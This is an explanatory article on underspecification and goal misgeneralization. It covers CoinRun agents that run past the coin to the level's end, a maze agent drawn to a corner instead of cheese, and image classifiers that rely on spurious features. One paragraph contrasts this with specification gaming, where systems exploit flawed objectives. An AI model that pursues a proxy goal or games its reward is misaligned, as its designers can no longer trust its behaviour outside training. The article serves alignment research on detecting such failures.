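# Multiple ground truths in CoinRun and image classification

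## How one training set can support several rules

In machine learning, the *ground truth* for a task is the set of correct answers that designers use to train and score a system. Training data can agree equally well with several rules that give different answers on new inputs. The data alone then don't settle which rule the system should learn, so a task can have more than one possible ground truth, although the term suggests only one. Two cases, one from a video game and one from photographs, are simple enough that we can count the competing rules.

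CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels. A character starts at the far left, dodges monsters and lava, and tries to reach a single coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used training levels in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training level. The image classification example uses photographs of faces with a word written across them. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD, so a system can sort the pictures perfectly by looking at the mouth or by reading the text.

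The system that sorts the photographs is a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. The system that plays CoinRun is an *agent*, which takes one action after another in an environment. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step, and its *policy* determines which action it takes in each situation. Training adjusts a classifier until its answers match the given labels, and adjusts a policy until it collects as much reward as possible. An input is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from conditions different from those in training, such as a level with the coin halfway along.

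We use *rule* for both an agent's goal and a classifier's labeling, because they raise the same difficulty. A *fitting rule* agrees with all the training rewards or labels. The *intended rule* is the fitting rule that the designers wanted the system to learn, and any other fitting rule is a *proxy*. A *conflict case* is an input or level on which two fitting rules give different answers, such as a smiling face marked with the word SAD. *Underspecification* means that the training data allow several rules that differ on new inputs. Which rule counts as the proxy depends on the designers' purpose. The written word is the proxy if they wanted an emotion detector, and the expression is the proxy if they wanted a text reader.

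### Counting the fitting rules

Expression and word are two features with two values each, which makes four types of photograph. The training labels cover two of them.

| Expression | Word | Training label | Expression only | Word only | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | HAPPY | happy | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| smiling | SAD | none | happy | sad | sad | happy |
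| not smiling | HAPPY | none | sad | happy | sad | happy |
| not smiling | SAD | sad | sad | sad | sad | sad |

Each of the two unlabeled rows can take either label, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the training set. If A is "the face smiles" and B is "the word is HAPPY", the four rules are A, B, A-and-B, and A-or-B.

When $n$ features always agree in training, the labels fix the answer for only two of the $2^n$ types of input: those with every feature and those with none. The other $2^n - 2$ types are open, so $2^{2^n - 2}$ rules fit the training data. That is 64 rules for three features, 16,384 for four and over a billion for five. CoinRun already has a third feature because the coin stands next to a wall, and Langosco and colleagues considered "move to the wall" as another explanation of what their agent had learned. With the coin, the right-hand end and the wall as features, 64 rules for when to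 give a reward fit the training data.

This way of counting treats two programs as one rule if they give the same answers on every type of input. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do the same thing more generally. They start from the set of all functions whose average error, or *risk*, on the training distribution is at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

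Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of functions the system could represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the risk of $f$. The set of low-risk functions is far too large to search, so they group functions that agree on every input in an unlabeled collection. This leaves a finite list of different ways to label those inputs. A held-out test set from the same source as the training data doesn't shorten the list, because every function in the set does well on it too.

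Speaking of "two ground truths" already excludes most of the list of possible rules. Somebody has decided that expression and word are serious candidates and that "happy only if both agree" is not. That is often reasonable, since people have names for expressions and for words, but the decision comes from outside the data. It also affects how far a new label narrows the choice of rule. Lee and colleagues describe a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, and point out that one labeled picture of a cow in the desert settles whether to go by animal or by background. This is true if those are the only two candidates. If all four rules are candidates, labeling that picture "cow" still leaves two, "cow if the animal is a cow" and "cow if the animal is a cow or the background is grass", and separating them requires a labeled picture of a camel on grass. In general, picking out one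 of the $2^{2^n-2}$ rules requires a label for each of the $2^n - 2$ open types.

Counting two-valued features is a simplification. Lee and colleagues built a toy problem on a plane, with labeled points in two opposite quadrants and none in the other two. They trained 20 classifiers on a shared network to fit the labels but differ on the unlabeled points. The resulting straight boundaries covered the whole range of lines that fit the labels, and nothing in the problem singles out two of those lines as the real candidates.

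*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explicitly narrows the problem to a finite set of human concepts that agree perfectly on the training data. The task is to recover one classifier for each concept. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that classifiers that fit the labels may come to disagree over an unrelated feature that no person would have listed.

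### Intended reward and proxy reward

For agents, the central term is *goal misgeneralization*: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a proxy. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ a different one. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the test environments, and write $\pi^R$ for a policy that earns as much of $R$ as possible. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if some $R'$ exists for which

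$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

In training, the same behavior is best for both $R$ and $R'$, and the agent behaves that way. In the test environments, the best behavior for $R$ differs from the best behavior for $R'$, and the agent follows $R'$. In CoinRun, $R$ gives a reward when the agent first gets the coin, and $R'$ gives one when it first reaches the right-hand end.

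Read literally, this definition also covers agents that have stopped functioning. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so an agent that jams itself against the first obstacle in a new level would also be following some $R'$. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such an agent from a competent one with the wrong goal by comparing two explanations of its path: that it is pursuing some reward from a given range of rewards, or that it is executing a policy with no goal behind it. On their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and the goal-directed explanation makes its paths more probable on average. In a small grid, they calculated that the goal-directed explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that walked to where the goal had been in training, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. They concede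 that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so for a game like CoinRun, researchers have to judge by watching what the agent does.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level cannot discourage the proxy. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy is optimal for the proxy but not for the true goal. Neither definition considers whether policies that are optimal for the true goal are also optimal for the proxy, because the purpose is to identify whether training can discourage the proxy. Moving the coin does not always produce a useful test, because an agent with either goal will run into the coin if it lies on the only path to the right-hand end.

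This can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from *specification gaming*, where designers write down a flawed objective and the system exploits the flaw. CoinRun's reward is correct because the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the system scores on its training reward. A system that games its specification scores high while doing something nobody wanted, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low once the setting changes.

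### Complete and incomplete correlation

Two features show *complete correlation* if they agree on every training example, and *incomplete* correlation if a few examples break the pattern. In Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird pictures, the correlation between bird type and background is incomplete. Most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, but some don't. A classifier that uses only the background gets these exceptions wrong, so it doesn't fit the training data perfectly. But if the exceptions make up 1 percent of the data, it is still 99 percent right, and it belongs to the near-optimal set of Lee and colleagues for any tolerated error rate of 1 percent or more. Designers can use the exceptions as evidence by finding them and giving them more weight, which they can't do under complete correlation because there are no exceptions.

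Some other source of information is needed, and a common one is unlabeled data from the new setting. The labeled training examples are called the *source data*, and the unlabeled examples are called the *target data*. The *mix rate* is the share of target data that are conflict cases. Daniels and colleagues define it, for any number of concepts, as the probability that at least two concepts disagree on an input. If 1,000 new photographs include 50 smiling faces marked SAD and 50 unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, the mix rate is 10 percent. If word and expression are independent and each splits the photographs in half, the mix rate is 50 percent. When the mix rate is zero, the target data contain no evidence that there are two rules to separate.

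Underspecification differs from *label noise*, where some of the labels are wrong. Every label in the photographs of faces is correct and consistent with all four rules in the table. More data can average out random errors, but another million photographs with matching words would not eliminate any of the four rules.

Disagreement between annotators, the people who supply the labels, is different again because it shows up in the data as two labels for one picture. Ten annotators who look at a smiling face marked HAPPY will all write "happy", including those who only read the word. They might well disagree about a smiling face marked SAD if nobody has told them whether to judge the face or the word, so annotator disagreement can appear on exactly the kind of picture that the training data leave out.

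When two features are imperfectly correlated, the examples where they disagree are hard to distinguish from label noise. Daniels and colleagues remark that these exceptions look like label bias from the viewpoint of the other concept. A smiling face marked SAD and labeled "happy" is the most informative picture in the set if the designers care about expressions, but a labeling error if they care about words. A cleaning procedure that deletes examples that break the general pattern would therefore delete the only evidence against the proxy.

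### Unidentifiable rewards and underspecified models

Researchers met the same ambiguity earlier in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Many rewards are consistent with any given behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons for this. *Representational* unidentifiability is harmless for predicting behavior, because multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, doesn't change the agent's choices. For example, Langosco and colleagues set the coin's reward to 10 and Armstrong and colleagues set it to 1, but the best policy is the same. (Amin and Singh also include the constant reward here, since no observation can exclude it.) *Experimental* unidentifiability is serious, because two rewards fit everything the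 observer has seen but would lead to different behavior somewhere else.

Amin and Singh give the example of a grid on which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or the agent may also value another square, y, and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. The observer can't tell which from this grid. The observer then moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding too. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely can determine any non-constant reward to a chosen precision (up to the harmless rescaling) with a small number of such experiments, which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. They call that much control unrealistic and go on to study experimenters with a limited set of environments. The result also assumes that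 the agent behaves optimally. Still, it shows that new environments can resolve the ambiguity, and Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when an agent doesn't meet the distinguishing situations until after training.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, extended the idea to supervised learning in general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission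 rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 percent.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained with only the random seed changed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The drop in accuracy could have many causes, but the wider spread suggests underspecification,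 because the copies had performed almost equally well on the ordinary test.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with *structural* failures, in which the misleading feature improves predictions on the training distribution. For instance, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a classifier that ignores the ink may lose accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues expect identically trained models to share a structural defect, whereas underspecification can make them differ.

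Training runs with different random seeds don't always learn different rules. The two goals in CoinRun fit the training levels equally well, yet Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of behavior in the new levels across several seeds. Differences between runs are good evidence that the data allow several rules, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they allow only one, because training may be biased toward the same proxy every time.

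## Testing which goal a CoinRun agent has learned

Researchers need conflict cases, such as levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, to find out which fitting rule a CoinRun agent follows. Langosco and colleagues watched their trained agent play such levels, then ran further tests to narrow down which goal it was pursuing.

### Training the agent and moving the coin

The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the attempt, or *episode*. Its network had no memory of earlier pictures of the game, so the agent chose each action from the current picture alone.

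The training method was *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which adjusts two outputs together. The *actor* is the policy, and gives a probability to each action. The *critic* estimates the *value* of the current situation, which is how much reward is still to come. Later rewards count slightly less, by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin 100 steps away is worth about 90 percent of a coin within reach. After the agent has played for a while, PPO compares the outcome of each action with the critic's estimate. It makes actions that turned out better than estimated more probable and those that turned out worse less probable, with a limit on how far one update can change the policy. It also moves the critic's estimates toward the rewards that the agent received. After training, the actor alone determines the actions.

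The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The levels had to be varied because an agent that trains on only a few tends to memorize sequences of moves. Such an agent would fail in any new level, and nobody could infer a goal from its failures.

In the test levels, the coin was at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues saw the same behavior in their own CoinRun experiment, where the agent kept dodging monsters and obstacles, went to the end of the level, and got no reward before time ran out.

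An agent can also miss the coin because it plays badly. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives. In the main experiment, they counted a failure of skill if the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end. They measured the rate of skill failures in training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and the rate of goal misgeneralization in levels with a randomly placed coin.

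*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* adds a direct check on skill in a different set of environments. Using batches of 256 distinguishing levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their trained policies on the proxy reward, which they had never used in training. Policies that did badly on the true goal could still earn the proxy reward, which an incapable policy could not have done.

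### How often an agent hits the coin by accident

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires the test reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define "low". This matters in CoinRun because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. If such an agent would collect the coin in 40 of 100 test levels, then a 40 percent success rate would be no evidence that the agent being tested seeks coins, though it might look like a half-learned goal.

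Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. This gives the misgeneralization rate of a policy that ignores the coin completely. Their actual agent misgeneralized less often than this, even when every training level had the coin at the end. (The rate drops much further if a few training levels have randomly placed coins.)

This result suggests that the coin attracted the agent somewhat and that "ignores the coin" is a little too strong. But the misgeneralization rate could also fall for another reason, because an episode counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent reaches the end of the level. If a visible coin in an unfamiliar place made the agent die or get stuck more often, the rate would fall even if the agent collected no more coins. Comparing how many visible and invisible coins the agent collected would separate these explanations.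 Langosco and colleagues plot the rates without stating the size of the gap, so it's hard to say how large the effect is.

Even a real increase in coins collected wouldn't show that the agent had partly learned the intended rule. The agent might go for a coin only when one is very close, or jump more often when an unfamiliar object appears ahead. The baseline is more useful for ruling out an overly generous interpretation of success than for interpreting a small difference.

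### The critic and the end wall

The coin is next to a wall, so the agent may have learned "move to the wall" rather than "move right". Langosco and colleagues tested both rules on the critic and the actor separately.

To test the critic, they compared its average output across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So the critic had learned to predict reward mostly from signs that the level was ending. Averaging could still hide an effect that depends on context, such as a coin mattering only when it's beside a wall.

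They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat this as weak evidence because the direction of the influence was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws kill the agent but sometimes seemed to raise the critic's output. These results suggest that the wall mattered more than the coin, but the coin may have mattered too.

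In an ordinary level, the end wall stops the agent whether the actor is heading for the wall or just heading right. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor's choices agreed with the critic's values, the agent would stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

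Nothing in training would have corrected this mismatch. Successful training episodes ended at the coin, beside the wall, so the agent was never on the far side of the wall. Moving right was a good choice all the way to the coin, and the critic's high value for the wall was also accurate.

The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's rule a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the actor learns from the critic, which had itself learned a proxy. They add that such a mismatch could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. There may be no single answer to which goal the agent learned, since "move right" better describes its behavior and "be at the wall" better describes what its critic predicts will lead to reward.

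The permeable wall rules out "stay at the wall" as the actor's rule, but it doesn't show that moving right is a goal in any strong sense, because a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same path.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' definition separates goals from habits by comparing an explanation of a path that involves a goal with one that doesn't. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) introduced this comparison, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and by its beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, while a thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. In the paper's framework, a *device* reacts to its inputs according to a table, while an *agent* chooses actions that serve some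 goal.

Each explanation gives an observed path $\tau$ a probability. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues, $R$ is a possible reward, $d$ is a possible device, and $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

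$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

To calculate $p(\tau \mid R)$, Orseau and colleagues first work out the best moves at every position for reward $R$. They assume the agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, then average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. With four possible moves and one best move at each step, a 10-step path has a probability of 1/11 if it contains no mistakes and 1/330 if it contains one.

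In their experiments, a device responds only to its last move and what is in the cell in front of it. The first time a situation occurs, the calculation gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the same move follows each time, its probability is 2/5 the second time, 3/6 the third, and so on. This favors the device explanation when a few situations keep recurring, each with the same move.

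The results are mostly what one would hope for. A path that ran in circles for 25 steps was over 200 million times more probable under the device explanation, while a path that went straight to a balloon was over 900 times more probable under the agent explanation. The test also tolerated inefficiency, classifying a system as an agent even though it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified a system that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although that system could be described as wanting to avoid walls. A CoinRun agent that presses right and jumps at obstacles could be classified as a device for the same reason.

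Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
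| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test gives the same result for a policy with the intended goal and one with a proxy. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the reward the policy earns or calculate which $R$ best explains its path. These cases were also easy because simple programs, not trained networks, generated the paths, and the right explanation was always among the candidate goals, which included every accessible square and the moving goal.

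For CoinRun, somebody would have to list the candidate goals and work out how an agent with each one would behave, which is straightforward on a small grid but not in a video game. One option is to train a new agent for each candidate reward. A training run took about 30 GPU-hours, so training one agent for each of the 64 rules that three features allow would take 1,920 GPU-hours. That's feasible, but five features already allow far too many rules. Estimating the probability of a particular path would also need many runs per rule. Langosco and colleagues add that it's generally hard to define a useful prior over goals.

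Later work has tried to extend this approach. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a related measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, with versions for known and unknown candidate goals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measurement can be objective, whether it uses behavior or a network's internals. In one of its examples, a single tennis match may not reveal whether a player wants to win or to win by a certain margin, which is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun. The objection is strongest against claims to have found the one true goal. Orseau and colleagues don't claim this, since they describe their probability as subjective and dependent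 on the observer's background knowledge. A test can also be useful without identifying a unique goal, because the permeable wall ruled out a specific candidate without any general theory of goals.

### Coin detectors inside a CoinRun network

Another approach is to look for evidence of the goal inside the network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. The agent failed about 1 level in 200. They calculated how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the critic's output and grouped the contributions into a few features. Some of these features responded to recognizable objects, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

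To check this, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove individual features. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 percent and left the agent's other abilities about the same. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20 percent of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They report such edits only for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coin feature affects where the agent goes.

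The coin did seem to affect the critic. Its estimate of the chance of success once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step, because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. This may not conflict with the other critic's lack of reaction to coins in the 950 images, since the shape was next to a wall, where coins always were in training, and the two critics belong to different networks.

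Hilton and colleagues explain some odd contributions by noting that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the critic can divide the credit between them in different ways. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the critic could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three critics make the same predictions in training, but a coin on its own in the middle of a level would raise their estimates by 1, 3 and 0 points, respectively.

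A critic may not rely on either object to estimate value. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, the critic's value estimate rose smoothly as the agent played, which suggested that the network had memorized how many steps remained.

The agent whose network has the coin feature runs past a coin in the middle of a level unless it hits the coin by chance. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. Finding a coin detector in a network is therefore poor evidence that the agent will seek coins. Detecting the coin may help the critic predict success while the actor relies on something else.

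### A maze agent with cheese and a corner

The best evidence about goals inside such networks comes from a maze game in which the agent is a mouse that gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents with the cheese in or near the top-right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent trained with the cheese always exactly in the corner ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

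Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents in detail. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some square, which they call the *decision square*. The mazes have no loops, so an agent that takes the route to the corner won't run into the cheese by accident, which avoids much of the base-rate problem in CoinRun.

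The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the decision square to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for path length, which suggests that cheese attracts the agent when it looks close.

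Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A single rule would also describe this behavior: "go to the cheese if it's near and to the corner otherwise." That rule fits the training mazes as well as "cheese" and "corner" do, and anyone who tested only for those two would miss it. Predictions based on the three distances are far from perfect, so other factors also affect the choice.

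They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of these appeared to track it. To test this, they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The agent's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's position, though other information in them also has some effect.

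In a more direct test, they set just one of that layer's 32,768 values, in a single channel, to a large positive number. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

They also recorded how putting cheese in a maze changed the network's activity, and subtracted that change while the agent played. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the change had no effect. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the change attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If each goal were a simple quantity that one could turn up or down, both adding and subtracting should have worked.

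Changing the channels changed where the agent went, so these experiments are stronger evidence than finding a feature that responds to cheese. They also show that the agent could locate the cheese and often went to it, but in some mazes went to the corner instead, so it had not simply learned the wrong goal.

### Measuring preferences across many agents

More recent work has tried to measure learned goals more systematically. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross, in a maze. They put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

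Their model gives each object a score $s$ for each agent, and predicts that the agent will choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If a cross scores one point more than a ring, and a ring one point more than a plus sign, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73 percent of the time and the cross over the plus sign 88 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. Their predictions were right for 89.73 percent of those remaining pairs. The agents had trained with a single goal object, so their reward did not require such consistent choices between two objects.

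This gives a ranking of objects instead of one goal, which is probably a better description of what these agents learn. The ranking depends on the agent's training history. Brown and Young trained 96 of the agents on one object and then on another, and found that preferences for the first object's features persisted even when the second object didn't share them. Someone who knew only the most recent reward would therefore get these agents' preferences partly wrong. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training goals, but they developed it on small mazes with a few shapes and colors, where it's clear which features to include.

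Another option is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of simple tests on its inputs. The paper's case study is a small grid where the goal is always in the top-right corner during training, but both the goal and the lava are in different places in the test levels. A reader can check whether any branch of the tree depends on the goal's position. Because the tree is the policy rather than a simplified copy of a network, there's no risk that it misrepresents the policy. But a tree that worked directly on CoinRun's pixels would be much harder to read, since a 64-by-64 color image contains 12,288 numbers.

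*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with *probes*, small models used to read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes are used to look for a language model's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. A successful probe shows that the information is present in that activity, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, like the edits to the maze agent's cheese channels.

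## Testing which labeling an image classifier has learned

An image classifier is easier to test than a CoinRun agent because it gives one answer per picture, with no path to interpret. The basic test is to build images in which the expression and the word conflict, such as smiling faces marked SAD and unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, and see which of the two the classifier's answers match.

### Worst-group accuracy

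An ordinary test score can hide the problem. Suppose a classifier has to separate water birds from land birds, and 95 percent of the birds appear against their usual background in both the training and the test pictures. These are invented results for 1,000 test pictures:

| Bird | Background | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water bird | water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| land bird | land | 475 | 472 | 99.4% |
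| water bird | land | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| land bird | water | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| all | | 1,000 | 945 | 94.5% |

The classifier is right 94.5 percent of the time, but almost always wrong when bird and background conflict. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is 4 percent. If bird and background always matched, the two conflict groups would be empty and worst-group accuracy would be about 99 percent.

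Researchers need to look at accuracy in the two conflict groups separately, because a low worst-group accuracy doesn't identify the rule a classifier has learned. Worst-group accuracy is zero for a classifier that uses only the background, one that requires both features, and one that accepts either. The first gets both conflict groups wrong, while the other two get only one wrong. Scores near 50 percent in both groups are also ambiguous, because the classifier could be guessing or following whichever feature is clearer in each picture.

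### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment with conflict images. The experiment tested whether *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, recognize objects by shape or by texture. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. All four networks in the experiment classified every source picture correctly, so they could recognize each cue on its own.

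People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told them there was no right answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

| Observer | Shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
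| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize.

A rule based on texture comes fairly close to fitting the ImageNet labels. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then replaced the texture of every training picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the shape answer 81 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the original pictures. The preference for texture was therefore not a fixed property of the architecture.

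### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the textures in the blended pictures also carried color and pieces of outline, and that style transfer strengthened the texture signal by spreading the texture over the background as well as the object. People may also have favored shape because the icons they clicked on were silhouettes.

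Their alternative is to degrade one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the patches, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to grayscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of 800 photographs, and this time people chose from written category names. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

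| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. But their tests suppressed shape more than texture. By their measures on a sample of ImageNet pictures, 6-by-6 shuffling left about 18 percent of the shape, while the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture. The drop to 27.6 percent with shuffling therefore reflects a much more thorough removal than the drop to 79.5 percent with smoothing.

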